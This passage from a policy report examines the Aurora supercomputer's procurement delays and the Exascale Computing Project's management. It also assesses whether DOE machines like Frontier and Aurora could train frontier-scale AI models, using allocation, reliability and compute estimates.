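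The revised schedule began with a two-year contract for non-recurring engineering, which DOE would fund. Construction would follow at the end of 2020, delivery in the first quarter of 2021 and full acceptance in early 2022. A timeline by Harms (2018), of Argonne's computing facility, places the engineering award before the change to the construction contract and includes reviews of the plan, the design and the new baseline. This order let Intel start development before the laboratory had settled the final terms.

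Coghlan says that the project set its new baseline in 2018 "after many reviews" and completed the contract changes in 2019 after more reviews. In March 2019, Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *U.S. Department of Energy and Intel to deliver first exascale supercomputer* put the contract's value at more than $500 million. Data Center Dynamics reported that Cray would receive more than $100 million of that. DOE had thus agreed to about two and a half times the original price for a machine more than five times as fast, without choosing a new supplier.

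Amending Aurora's contract took longer than awarding Frontier's through a competition. DOE presented the new plan for Aurora in September 2017, and the revised contract was announced 18 months later. Oak Ridge went from a request for proposals to a contract for Frontier in 13 months, and announced it two months after Aurora's. Some of Aurora's extra time went into engineering that had to come first anyway.

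The redesigned Aurora had to sustain at least one exaflop and perform fifty times better on representative applications than the 20-petaflop machines of 2012. Argonne added benchmarks for machine learning and data analysis to the original CORAL tests. Rick Stevens, who led computing at the laboratory, said that both training and running AI models mattered for the new design (The Next Platform).

To meet these targets, Intel proposed combining its Xeon processors with a new GPU, later named Ponte Vecchio. Cray's Slingshot network replaced Intel's, which Intel had abandoned. Intel had no record as a supplier of data-centre GPUs, and the chip needed a 7-nanometre manufacturing process that was not yet in production. DOE ordered it after the previous chip, which relied on a late Intel process, had failed. Stevens defended the choice, saying that the laboratory had to take risks on new technology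 to push computing forward.

Software teams had to prepare for a GPU that did not yet exist. Argonne picked 15 early science projects, divided equally among simulation, data analysis and machine learning, with more than 240 members in total. In August 2019 they could practise on 20 nodes with Intel's integrated graphics, which were related to the planned GPU but far less powerful. Coghlan told a conference that month that the project had been a long and winding road but was on track for 2021.

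### The second chip delay

In July 2020 Intel's chief executive, Robert Swan, announced that the new process was 12 months late because it yielded too few working chips. Researchers and analysts quoted in a New York Times report, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, thought this made on-time delivery almost impossible. Swan suggested that outside factories might make the main part of Ponte Vecchio, with delivery in late 2021 or early 2022. Intel later had the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produce the GPU's compute tiles, the pieces that do the arithmetic.

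This change also undid part of the case for Aurora. DOE had hoped to counter Chinese competition with chips made in the United States, and Intel had promised to supply three kinds from its factories in Oregon, Arizona and New Mexico. AMD relied on TSMC from the start for the chips in Frontier and El Capitan. A preference for domestic manufacturing had left DOE with fewer suppliers, but it still ended up depending on Taiwan for chips.

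In October 2020 DOE's under secretary for science, Paul Dabbar, confirmed that Frontier would come before Aurora. Data Center Dynamics reported that DOE was discussing different options with Intel. Barbara Helland, who ran the DOE office that pays for these machines, said the department's project budgets allowed for extra cost and delay (Shilov, in *US Government's Aurora Supercomputer Delayed Due to Intel's 7nm Setback*).

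By then Argonne had less reason to drop its contract with Intel than in 2017. At Frontier's pace, a new competition opened in October 2020 would have produced a working machine in October 2025, nine months later than Aurora. Argonne might have saved time by asking Intel or Cray to fit AMD or Nvidia GPUs, but the software teams had spent years working with Intel's programming tools, and choosing AMD would have made all three exascale machines dependent on its processors. DOE and Argonne renegotiated the delivery plan and waited for Intel's GPUs.

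Like the Ponte Vecchio GPU, Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors, two of which go into every node, were late (The Next Platform). Even if Argonne had found another GPU in 2020, it would still have had to find another processor or wait longer.

### Who paid for the delays

Intel took an accounting charge for Aurora in the last quarter of 2021, which The Next Platform reported as a $300 million write-off by Intel Federal, the subsidiary that held the contract. In MarketBeat's *Intel Q3 2021 Earnings Call Transcript* (2021), Intel forecasts revenue of $18.3 billion for that quarter and a gross margin of about 53.5 percent, or 55 percent without a one-time charge. The 1.5-point difference in margin comes to about $275 million, which supports the reported figure.

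Pat Gelsinger, who had replaced Swan as chief executive, linked the charge to changes in Aurora's timetable and specifications and to the structure of Intel's contracts. He expected to reverse some of it the following year as a larger share of the chips came out working. His explanation suggests that the price was largely fixed and that Intel, not DOE, had to pay the higher cost of making the hardware.

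The only contract value DOE has announced is more than $500 million, and what it finally paid remains unclear. The Next Platform later speculated that the write-off amounted to a discount, and that Argonne might have paid a net $200 million, the price of the original machine. The write-off doesn't establish this, because a supplier can take a loss on a contract even when the customer pays in full.

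Congress had funded Aurora on time. GAO found that it provided $480 million for Aurora from fiscal year 2017 through 2020, compared with $338 million for Frontier. Both figures include site preparation and non-recurring engineering. In 2022 DOE also received about $164 million for its science computing programme under the Inflation Reduction Act and planned to use it to pay down computer leases, according to the minutes of its advisory committee, ASCAC (2022). That money went to three computing centres, including Argonne, so it does not measure the cost of Aurora's delay.

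Researchers lost time because of the delays. Argonne's largest machine until 2021 was Theta, at 11.7 petaflops, or 15.6 with a GPU extension added in 2020, according to the timeline in *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (Martin, 2025). Theta's original 11.7 petaflops was little more than Mira's 10 in 2012, and Oak Ridge had a 200-petaflop machine from 2018. Scientists could apply for time at Oak Ridge, but they were then competing for one large machine instead of two.

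Argonne partly filled the gap with Polaris, which it announced in August 2021. Polaris has 560 nodes with 2,240 Nvidia A100 GPUs and a peak of 44 petaflops (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and AMD-Powered Polaris Supercomputer*). That was almost four times Theta's original speed, but less than a twentieth of what Argonne had ordered from Intel. Argonne could use Polaris to prepare programs for GPUs in general, but not to test them on Intel's GPUs. The chips in Polaris had been on the market for over a year, and Martin dates the machine to 2021, the year it was announced. Argonne could therefore buy an Nvidia machine quickly, under the same rules as Aurora, when it accepted an existing product at a modest size.

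### From installation to general use

Intel began installing Aurora's infrastructure in 2021. It finished installing the compute blades, the trays that hold the processors, on 22 June 2023, more than two years after the delivery date in the 2017 plan. Intel's *Aurora Supercomputer Blade Installation Complete* lists 10,624 blades with 63,744 GPUs and 21,248 Xeon processors.

The final GPUs were slower than Intel had suggested. In October 2021 Gelsinger said that Ponte Vecchio was performing well ahead of the contract's targets, so Aurora would comfortably exceed two exaflops instead of one. The Next Platform calculated a peak of 2.43 exaflops, based on 9,000 nodes and a published speed of 45 teraflops per GPU. Intel later raised the rating of the standalone product to 52 teraflops, but the version in Aurora runs at 31.5, probably to limit heat. At that speed, 9,000 nodes would have had a peak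 of only 1.7 exaflops, so Intel evidently added nodes to get back to about two.

Aurora entered the TOP500 in November 2023 in second place, with 585 petaflops from about half the machine. The Next Platform had predicted first place and at least 1.31 exaflops. In May 2024 Argonne and Intel reached 1.012 exaflops with 9,234 nodes, 87 percent of the total, which made Aurora the second machine on the list to pass an exaflop. The result exceeded the 2019 target by about 1 percent. Aurora's score had not changed by the November 2026 list, while Frontier's rose by almost a quarter between its first entry and the latest list.

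| | 2015 plan | 2019 plan | As built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 2018 | 2021 | June 2023 |
| Main processor | Knights Hill | New Intel GPU | Ponte Vecchio GPU |
| Nodes | More than 50,000 | More than 9,000 | 10,624 |
| Peak speed (exaflops) | 0.18 | About 1.4, by outside estimate | 1.98 |
| Measured speed (exaflops) | No target published | At least 1 | 1.012 |
| Memory (petabytes) | More than 7 | More than 10 | 20.4 |
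| Power (megawatts) | About 13 | Up to 40, by outside estimate | 38.7 in the 2024 test |
| Contract value | About $200 million | More than $500 million | Final cost unclear |

Aurora as built has 11 times the peak speed planned for the machine Argonne first ordered, and uses about three times the power. Much of the gain came from improvements in chips during the delays and from a budget that more than doubled.

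Aurora is less efficient than Frontier. It reached 51 percent of its theoretical peak in the ranking test, or about 59 percent counting only the nodes that took part, while Frontier reaches about two-thirds. Aurora also draws 14 megawatts more than Frontier for a lower score, so Frontier does about twice as much work per watt. DOE pays for the electricity, and at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, the extra power would cost nearly $9 million in a year of continuous running. The purchase prices were closer, at about $490 per measured teraflop for Aurora and $440 for Frontier, if DOE paid Intel the full $500 million.

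Early science teams used Aurora in 2024, and Argonne opened it to all its research programmes in January 2025. At the ribbon-cutting that July, the laboratory's director, Paul Kearns, called the machine a strategic national asset (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne and partners celebrate Aurora supercomputer's impact on science*).

### Supplier failure or procurement failure

Frontier is a good comparison for Aurora because the two projects had much in common. In each, a laboratory contractor bought the machine for the same DOE office under the same project rules. The revised Aurora contract and the Frontier contract date from the same spring and called for delivery in the same year. Both machines used Cray's cabinets and network, and the biggest difference was that Aurora used Intel's chips while Frontier used AMD's.

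Aurora opened to all users almost 22 months after Frontier because Intel failed to make the chips on time. Frontier's last cabinet arrived 20 months before Aurora's last blades, so nearly the whole gap arose before the hardware was in place. After those deliveries, Argonne took 19 months to open Aurora and Oak Ridge took almost 18 to open Frontier. If government purchasing had caused Aurora's second delay, it should have delayed Frontier too. A shortage of funds does not explain the difference either, since Congress had given Aurora more money than Frontier by 2020.

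Responsibility for the first delay is harder to assign. Intel failed to deliver Knights Hill, but DOE decided to turn a 2018 machine into an exascale machine for 2021. Argonne could probably have had a copy of Summit running by 2020. The three-year delay was partly due to DOE's change in requirements, which a private buyer might also have made, so Intel was not solely responsible.

DOE's procurement decisions also made Intel's failures more damaging. The department wanted Argonne's machine to differ from Oak Ridge's, and it let one company supply the processors and lead the whole project. Buying different designs protected the country's science programme, since Frontier arrived while Aurora was delayed, but it did much less for Argonne, which had no second supplier ready to take over. DOE's reviewers had also approved a plan that relied on another unproven Intel manufacturing process after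 the last one had failed.

One comparison cannot show how often a chip supplier will be late. AMD could have been late instead of Intel, which would have delayed Frontier. NNSA also had to wait for El Capitan's chip, though for less time and partly by choice. The laboratories shared the risk of ordering chips years before they existed, which gave Oak Ridge early access to a new GPU but delayed Argonne by two years. A federal AI programme could avoid much of that risk by ordering accelerators already in mass production, as Argonne did for Polaris. It would still face the year and a half that both Argonne and Oak Ridge needed between the last delivery and general use, which Intel's failures cannot explain.

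## The Exascale Computing Project

The Exascale Computing Project (ECP) prepared software for Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora, and funded early research at companies that hoped to supply them. It ran from 2016 to 2024 and cost about $1.8 billion, roughly three times the price of Frontier, but it did not buy the machines. DOE managed it under Order 413.3B, whose rules were written mainly for construction projects. A federal AI programme would also have to produce a great deal of software, so ECP is a useful test of how well those rules suit software development.

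### What the money bought

According to GAO, DOE's wider exascale effort had three parts: ECP, further application work for individual DOE missions, and the machines with their facilities. DOE obligated $2.2 billion for all three from fiscal year 2016 through 2020. About $897 million went to the machines and facilities in that period, leaving roughly $1.3 billion for software and research. The $1.8 billion covers only ECP, but through the end of the project. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count several years of ECP funding twice.

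DOE initially gave ECP a larger role in hardware. Its *FY 2017 Congressional Budget* included a focus area for exascale systems, which covered engineering work by vendors and the purchase of prototypes. By January 2020, the laboratories' computing centres were solely responsible for buying and installing the machines, as Doug Kothe, then ECP's director, explained in the project's *Project Update* (2020). ECP therefore had to promise results on computers whose delivery it did not control.

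The Office of Science provided $1.33 billion of the budget and NNSA the other $0.49 billion. Late in the project, about 1,000 people worked in 81 research teams, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *ECP Update* (2023). All 17 DOE laboratories and dozens of universities took part, with six of the laboratories as leaders.

The teams developed 24 applications, including simulations of wind farms, small nuclear reactors, earthquakes and the power grid. Other teams worked on about 70 pieces of system software, such as compilers, mathematical libraries and tools for handling data. ECP tested these products together and released them as a free collection called E4S. It also paid engineers at the computing centres to help install and tune the software.

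DOE's policy of buying different designs made this work harder, because a program written for AMD's GPUs would not run on Intel's. Many teams used Kokkos or RAJA, software layers that let the same program run on several makers' chips. Kothe said in 2020 that 15 or 16 of nearly 50 programs had committed to them. The machines' prices do not include this extra programming.

### PathForward

In June 2017 DOE awarded research contracts to AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel and Nvidia under its PathForward programme. DOE offered $258 million over three years, and the companies had to pay at least 40 percent of the total cost (AnandTech's *US Dept. of Energy Awards $258M to Develop Exascale Supercomputer Technology*). The total was therefore at least $430 million. The work took four years and more than $280 million of federal money, according to Kothe's retrospective talk *Exascale Computing Project* (2025).

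Unlike the non-recurring engineering in the machine contracts, PathForward began before the laboratories had chosen their vendors. The companies could use the results in their bids, and DOE hoped to have enough strong bidders that it could buy at least two exascale machines. PathForward tied its research payments to 267 agreed milestones.

*DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024), the last director's final report, traces several products in the machines to PathForward and two earlier programmes, FastForward and DesignForward. All three machines use Cray's Slingshot network and Shasta system design. AMD's work on nodes led to the designs in Frontier and El Capitan, and Aurora uses DAOS, a storage system that also grew out of these programmes.

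Other investments were less successful. IBM and Nvidia supplied none of the three machines. HPE planned a network based on an open standard called Gen-Z, according to CDRinfo's *U.S. Department of Energy Awards Six Research Contracts Totaling $258 Million* (2017), but HPE bought Cray and delivered Slingshot instead. Intel's chips were late despite the funding.

DOE's share averaged about $12 million per company per year, so the money probably influenced designs more than it paid for their development. AMD might have built much the same GPU without it. The companies met all 267 milestones, but a company could meet a milestone by finishing a piece of research that no one would use. Kothe thinks more flexible milestones would have given both sides a better return, perhaps through more work on new kinds of memory and optical links.

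### Construction rules for software

Order 413.3B covered projects above $50 million and required the sponsor to show more at each critical decision. The table lists ECP's dates alongside the requirements described in GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining* and DOE's current order.

| Decision | What the sponsor must show | ECP's date |
|---|---|---|
| CD-0 | A gap in capability and a rough cost range, without tying the need to one solution | 28 July 2016 |
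| CD-1 | A comparison of alternatives, a conceptual design and a preliminary cost range | 3 January 2017 |
| CD-2 | A mature design with a fixed scope, total cost, completion date and minimum results | 25 February 2020 |
| CD-3 | A final design and readiness to carry out the work | 25 February 2020, with some early purchases approved on 3 January 2017 |
| CD-4 | Achievement of the minimum results and readiness for operation or closeout | Final review on 17 April 2024 |

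The Office of Science has been generally exempt from the order since 2011, but officials told GAO that they follow the order's principles. For ECP, DOE promised Congress a version tailored to fast-moving research. This version combined CD-2 with CD-3 and let research begin long before either, so ECP was more than three years old when DOE set its baseline for scope, cost and schedule.

The Department of Energy still used some construction terms for ECP. Its *FY 2024 Congressional Budget Justification* (2023) gives a date for the project's "final design" and lists $695 million of its spending, mostly on finishing software, as construction.

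About 25 technical leaders spent eight months preparing the baseline, with help from a project office of 30 to 40 people. They had to lay out hundreds of millions of dollars of work through 2024, with thousands of milestones, and show that they had allowed for risks. Independent reviewers examined the plan for three days in December 2019 and reported on 6 February 2020. An advisory board met on 25 February, and Under Secretary Dabbar approved the baseline the same day, according to the Department of Energy's *High Performance Computing (Exascale/Artificial Intelligence)* (2020).

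Software teams learn what they need as they go, so ECP planned distant work only in outline and added detail later. Managers could change the plan through formal requests. Diachin counts 366 such requests after the baseline, with a net value of $107.3 million. In February 2024, $29.1 million remained in contingency, the reserve for unforeseen costs. If all the changes drew on that reserve, it began at about $136 million, or 7.5 percent of the total budget.

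Managers tracked progress using earned value, which compares the budgeted cost of finished work with its actual cost. By early 2024 ECP's ratio was 1.02, so each dollar spent had produced $1.02 of planned work. Independent reviewers also checked progress, risks and earlier recommendations every year.

### Results against the plan

ECP had four performance measures. Each had a minimum, which ECP had to reach before DOE could approve completion, and a more ambitious full target.

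| Measure | Minimum | Full target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications performing at least 50 times better than in 2016 | 6 of 11 | All 11 solving a harder "stretch" problem | 10 of 11 reached the 50-fold goal |
| Applications able to solve a new problem that needs an exascale machine | 7 of 14 | All 14 solving a stretch problem | 12 of 14 solved the basic problem |
| Integration of 76 software products | 34 of 68 points | 68 points | 63.5 points |
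| PathForward milestones | 214 of 267 | 267 | 267 |

ECP easily passed every minimum, but only PathForward reached its full target. The minimums were low, since ECP could have met them even if half the applications had failed. Even the 50-fold goal was less ambitious than it sounds, because Frontier's peak speed is about 100 times that of the 20-petaflop machines in service when the project began.

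Better software nevertheless made a large difference. Nine applications had passed the goal by early 2024, and seven of them had improved by factors of more than 270, far more than the hardware alone would explain. In one materials program, an engineer made a small, years-old piece of code 40 times faster. Outside experts checked each result before the federal project director signed it off, a process that took roughly one to three months.

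DOE told Congress in its *FY 2025 Congressional Justification* (2024) that ECP had finished "under budget and ahead of schedule". The project's finances support the budget claim. In April 2024 it had $4 million of costs remaining and nearly $60 million in contingency and savings, so it was on course to finish about 3 percent below its limit.

ECP's technical work ended in December 2023, six months later than planned, because its teams had to wait for access to the exascale machines. The two extensions cost $58 million, more than half the net value of all the changes. ECP still had five months to spare before its official deadline of September 2024 because the baseline included extra time.

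### Whether the discipline was worth it

Supporters of formal management can point to software that was ready when researchers needed it. All ECP teams had access to Frontier by April 2023, when it opened to general use, and 16 Office of Science applications met their goals on it. Teams began running on the full Aurora in November 2023, more than a year before Argonne opened it to everyone. Kothe says that shared measures made teams cooperate and that milestones gave them a sense of urgency. Congress and the White House budget office liked having measurable results.

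Some older evidence also supports reviews. GAO found in 2008 that frequent peer reviews had helped the Office of Science catch problems early, and the next year it removed the office from its list of high-risk programmes. But ECP's teams also had seven years of stable funding, which Kothe calls a game-changer. No similar project had such funding without the same rules, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

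Kothe also gives the best account of the drawbacks, and roughly guesses that unneeded process wasted about 10 percent of the project's money and time, or around $180 million and eight months. Senior leaders were mostly unavailable for two or three months before each review, and many teams found ECP funding painful at first. But Kothe estimates that project status saved 10 percent by exempting the money from two levies that support other research. If both guesses are right, ECP itself roughly broke even, though the other research received less money.

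The fixed plan was more of a problem when the field changed. DOE approved the baseline three months before OpenAI introduced GPT-3, an early large language model, and technical work ended a year after the release of ChatGPT. Kothe says that ECP arguably spent less than 5 percent of its budget on AI, which would be under $90 million. It took six months to persuade the sponsors to start any formal AI work, which began with $500,000 for each of eight laboratories. Kothe says people treated the 2016 statement of mission need as "Commandments".

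The rules allowed changes, but nearly all were small. Of the 366 requests, 93 adjusted the scope, with a net value of $15.7 million, less than 1 percent of the budget. ECP could have asked for more money and a later deadline to do more on AI, and Kothe wonders whether it should have. Moving existing money to AI would have broken promises to some of the ten DOE offices expecting applications. The order therefore explains only part of the missed opportunity, since any programme with that many customers would have found it hard to change direction. A stable plan was probably worth having for scientific simulation, but a frontier AI developer would need to be able to drop half its plan within a year.

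Because ECP was managed as a project, it also had to end. In 2020 a DOE advisory panel urged the department to set up a permanent software programme, but ECP finished without a formal next phase. Diachin reports that the lack of a coordinated plan distracted staff and caused the project to lose key people. Only about half the application teams kept at least 50 percent of their ECP funding. An AI programme organised this way could lose its engineers just as its first model was ready.

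DOE relaxed the rules in August 2026, when it replaced Order 413.3B with 413.3C (Department of Energy, *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets*, 2026). Officials can now give the laboratory's contractor authority over most projects below $300 million, and the strictest category starts at $1 billion instead of $750 million. A project the size of ECP would still be in that category, as would an AI cluster costing several billion dollars. A sponsor might still try to avoid the order, as NNSA did for El Capitan. GAO warned in July 2026 that DOE had set no specific goals or measures for its streamlining, so the department may not be able to tell whether lighter rules save time or only delay the discovery of problems.

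## Training AI models on government supercomputers

Researchers train AI models on Frontier and Aurora, but their largest language-model runs have used only a small part of either machine's capacity. The laboratories that run them share each machine among many projects instead of giving one team a whole cluster for months. This affects who gets computing time, how long a job may run and how quickly staff must fix faults.

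### How a laboratory shares a machine

Oak Ridge divides Frontier's time among three programmes. About 60 percent goes to INCITE, a yearly competition open to researchers from universities, government laboratories and industry. Another 30 percent goes to a DOE competition called the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), and the laboratory's computing director awards the remaining 10 percent. DOE allows some variation, and insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) gives ALCC's share as 10 to 30 percent of each machine. INCITE awards follow the calendar year. According to OLCF, applications for 2026 closed on 16 June 2025, so successful teams had to wait more than six months to start.

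Winners of computing time receive a budget of node-hours (one node for one hour) and submit jobs to a queue. The scheduler starts each job when enough nodes are free. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (Graziani, Lusch and Messer, 2026) notes that jobs can typically run for no more than 12 or 24 hours. Under those limits, a 90-day training run would need at least 90 consecutive jobs, and each could wait in the queue unless the laboratory reserved the nodes.

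DOE wants large jobs on its largest machines. It required at least 35 percent of Frontier's node-hours in 2024 to go to jobs using a fifth or more of the nodes. The *2024 OLCF Operational Assessment Report* (Abraham, Abston et al., 2025) gives the actual share as 58 percent, down from 79 percent in 2023. One fluid simulation used 33,880 GPUs, or 90 percent of the machine. The queue can therefore handle jobs that use almost any number of nodes, but not jobs that last for months.

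User jobs occupied 87 percent of Frontier's available node-hours in 2024. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility reports 95 percent for Polaris, a smaller machine, that year. Large jobs probably explain part of the gap, because some nodes sit idle while the scheduler collects enough of them to start one. A team with the whole cluster to itself would avoid this idle time.

The Oak Ridge facility supported 2,072 users and 639 projects in 2024, including those on its older machine, Summit. Its staff handled 3,562 requests for help and resolved 97 percent within three working days. Users normally get at least 72 hours' notice of regular maintenance, and laboratory staff and the vendor's engineers must agree to it first.

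Oak Ridge screens its users, checks projects for export controls, and has a separate "enhanced" security enclave on Frontier for some projects. A government that wanted to keep a model secret would probably need a classified network like El Capitan's and staff with security clearances to run it.

### How often the machines fail

Frontier was available to users for 98.5 percent of 2024, against a target of 85 percent. Its availability was 99.8 percent when scheduled maintenance is excluded. The whole machine went down about once every 665 hours for any reason, and about once every 2,192 hours without warning. A 90-day training run would have about three full outages, probably only one of them unplanned.

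Those figures exclude single-node failures, which are far more common. Graziani and colleagues estimate one failure for every 50,000 node-hours on Frontier. At that rate, a job using all 9,408 nodes would lose a node about every 5.3 hours, or roughly 400 times in 90 days. Jobs probably fail a little more often than that, because some fail without a node failing.

A single fault can end a tightly coupled job, according to *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (2026), so long jobs save checkpoints. Saving too often wastes time on writing files, and saving too seldom means repeating more work after a failure. The best interval is roughly

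√(2 × time to write a checkpoint × average time between failures).

Graziani and colleagues applied a more exact version of this rule to 331,640 jobs that ran on Frontier in 2024. If every job checkpointed at its best interval, the machine would lose 4.3 percent of its computing time: 1.2 percent to writing checkpoints, 2.8 percent to repeated work and 0.3 percent to restarts. With no checkpoints during a job, it would lose 8.6 percent. These figures are modeled because the researchers did not know how often users saved their work or which jobs had failed.

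Larger jobs lose a greater share of their time. In the model, each node saves 200 gigabytes to shared storage, so a checkpoint of a job that uses the full machine would take about five minutes. The best interval between checkpoints would be a little under an hour, and the job would lose about 18 percent of its time.

AI training should do better than that, because a language model's checkpoint is much smaller. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs about 24 terabytes of memory during training. Frontier could write that much in about four seconds at the speed most jobs get. Most of the lost time would then come from restarting. If each restart took 15 minutes, about 7 percent of the time would be lost in total. Some training jobs could continue without the failed node by dropping its share of the data, provided other nodes held the same part of the model.

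Allcock and colleagues (2025) report in *Aurora* that the Aurora supercomputer's failure rates are in line with those of large AI training clusters. An automated system diagnoses faults and repairs some of them. It also runs a random selection of tests before each job, partly to find chips that give wrong answers without reporting an error, which could spoil days of training before anyone noticed.

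A long training run also needs spare hardware. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examines two and a half years of errors on Delta, a research machine with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. It projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover GPU failures. Private clusters face the same problem, so unreliable hardware is not a reason to think the government would do worse.

### What researchers have trained

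The best-known language-model work on Frontier is *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash et al., 2023), which tested models with 22 billion, 175 billion and one trillion parameters. The largest would not fit on even a hundred GPUs. The team therefore split the calculations within each layer across several GPUs, assigned successive layers to different groups of GPUs, and trained copies of the split model on different data. They also had to adapt training software written for Nvidia's chips to run on AMD's.

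The smallest model ran at 38 percent of the GPUs' theoretical peak, and the trillion-parameter model ran at 32 percent on 3,072 GPUs. These were speed tests, and the team did not train the trillion-parameter model to completion.

Efficiency fell in a larger test described in *Democratizing AI* (2025), in which the study's training software reached 1.38 exaflops on 16,384 of Frontier's GPUs, about 22 percent of their peak. The study also lists another team's run on 12,288 Nvidia A100 GPUs, which reached 55 percent. The study's own software reached only 23 percent on 6,144 Nvidia H100s, so Frontier's AMD chips do not fully explain the gap.

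On Aurora, an AI job has come closer to using the whole machine. AERIS is a weather model developed at Argonne, and its training software sustained about 10.2 exaflops on 10,080 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes. *AERIS* (2025) gives each GPU's 16-bit peak as 458 trillion operations per second, so the software reached about 37 percent of peak. This speed test of a weather model shows that a government machine can run one AI job at nearly full size, but it doesn't show that the machine could train a language model for months.

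Argonne's main language-model effort is AuroraGPT, a series of models for scientific work. ALCF's *AuroraGPT* sets out plans for models with 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, each trained on about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The runs so far have been much smaller. *AuroraGPT: Training Foundation Models on Supercomputers* describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 64 nodes and a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 256 and then 520 nodes.

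The AuroraGPT project gets its time on Aurora through INCITE, as other award winners do. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes the project as internally funded by Argonne, and a project with that status probably could not displace the machine's other users.

Intel's engineers have trained a family of larger models, called Mula, on the Aurora supercomputer (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*). Most of these models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 67.0 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 68.5 percent for a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI trained on somewhat more data. Aurora's unusual chips and software can therefore train a sound model.

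Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, which gives a rough size for each run.

| Model | GPUs | Tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT, 7 billion parameters | 384 | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²² |
| AuroraGPT, 2 billion | Up to 3,120 | 7 trillion | 8 × 10²² |
| Mula, 7 billion (1.3 billion active) | 1,536 | 4 trillion | 3 × 10²² |
| Mula, 220 billion (10 billion active) | 1,536 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ |

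The largest Mula model was trained on only a fortieth as much data as the smaller one because the engineers wanted to show that their software worked at that size. They also ran it on up to 6,144 GPUs, a tenth of Aurora's total, and kept about 90 percent scaling efficiency, meaning each GPU worked about 90 percent as fast as in a run on 192 GPUs. Scaling efficiency doesn't measure how close the GPUs came to their theoretical peak, so this figure is not comparable with the 32 percent on Frontier.

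Much of the AI work on these machines is smaller still. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) describes how an existing 8-billion-parameter model was trained further on astronomy papers, which took ten hours on 184 Frontier nodes. Lockwood complains in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...* that DOE's speakers talk about trillion-parameter models and then cite scientific models with a few billion parameters that train in hours. Lockwood thinks DOE must decide which it wants, because the two have little in common.

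DOE currently plans to serve many users. Its AI programme, the Genesis Mission, connects the laboratories' computers and data, and a consortium within it develops shared models and tools. ALCF's *Genesis Mission* describes Aurora's role as a mix of simulation, AI and data analysis.

Sharing a supercomputer with other users also makes a training run take longer. A French team took about three months to train a 7-billion-parameter model called Lucie on Jean Zay, a national research supercomputer, using about 575,000 GPU-hours, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). The part of the machine the team used has 1,456 GPUs, which together could have supplied the same GPU-hours in about 16 days.

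### What Frontier could train in 90 days

Frontier has 37,632 GPUs, each with a peak of 383 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Together they have a peak of 14.4 exaflops. Suppose one team had the whole machine for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and kept it at 30 percent of peak:

14.4 × 10¹⁸ × 0.30 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about 400 times the larger AuroraGPT runs. It would fall within the range Dash and colleagues gave for training a trillion-parameter model, from 6 × 10²⁴ operations for one trillion tokens to 1.8 × 10²⁶ for 30 trillion. Frontier could train a model of that size on about 5.6 trillion tokens.

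Companies rarely publish how much computing they used to train their models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI estimated that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Frontier could have trained GPT-4 in under two months but would have needed more than three and a half years to train Grok 4.

For late 2026, cluster size is a better guide than estimates for individual models. The table assumes the same 90 days and 30 percent efficiency for each system. The last row uses the size that Epoch AI's growth trend implies for the largest site.

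| System | Accelerators | 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 37,632 | 14.4 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Aurora | 63,744 | 29.2 | 6.8 × 10²⁵ |
| El Capitan | 44,544 | About 44 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 H100 equivalents | 99 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest private site, November 2026 | About 1.3 million H100 equivalents | About 1,290 | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |

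On these figures, the largest private site could do about 90 times as much training as Frontier and 30 times as much as El Capitan. If only a tenth of the site were free for training, it could still do more training than any one of the government machines.

Several of the assumptions about Frontier are optimistic. The best evidence for 30 percent efficiency comes from a test on less than a tenth of its GPUs, and the larger test reached 22 percent. The calculation also assumes that every GPU works for the full 90 days, with no failures and no spares. With 22 percent efficiency, a tenth of the nodes in reserve and 7 percent of the time lost to failures, the total drops to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Better software could recover some of this loss, as the weather model on Aurora suggests. However, the 90 days don't include the trial runs a developer needs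 beforehand or the further training needed afterwards.

### What a frontier training run would require

The first change would be exclusive use. Using all of Frontier's nodes for 90 days would take 20.3 million node-hours. That is more than half of what Oak Ridge promised INCITE projects for all of 2024, and more than ALCC projects used that year. DOE would have to delay or cancel work it had already chosen through open competition.

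The time limits and the 60/30/10 split are operating policies, which DOE could change without buying anything. Oak Ridge has set up a new allocation programme quickly before. When it decided to keep Summit for an extra year, it got DOE's agreement in September 2023, reviewed 169 proposals and had projects running by late January. But Summit was an old machine with no other commitments for 2024, and taking a quarter of a year from the users of a current machine would meet much more resistance.

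The software would also need work, because developers wrote much of the existing training software for Nvidia's GPUs, which neither Frontier nor Aurora uses. On Aurora, Vooturi and colleagues wrote their own training library and made some models train up to 1.7 times as fast by rewriting key parts. They also had to prevent thousands of GPUs from reading the same model file at once, which could hang the storage system. Their software replaces a failed node with a spare and restarts the run automatically. It also alternates between two checkpoints in case the machine fails while writing one. A government team could reuse such tools, but would still have to test them on the full machine for weeks at a time, which the current queues don't allow.

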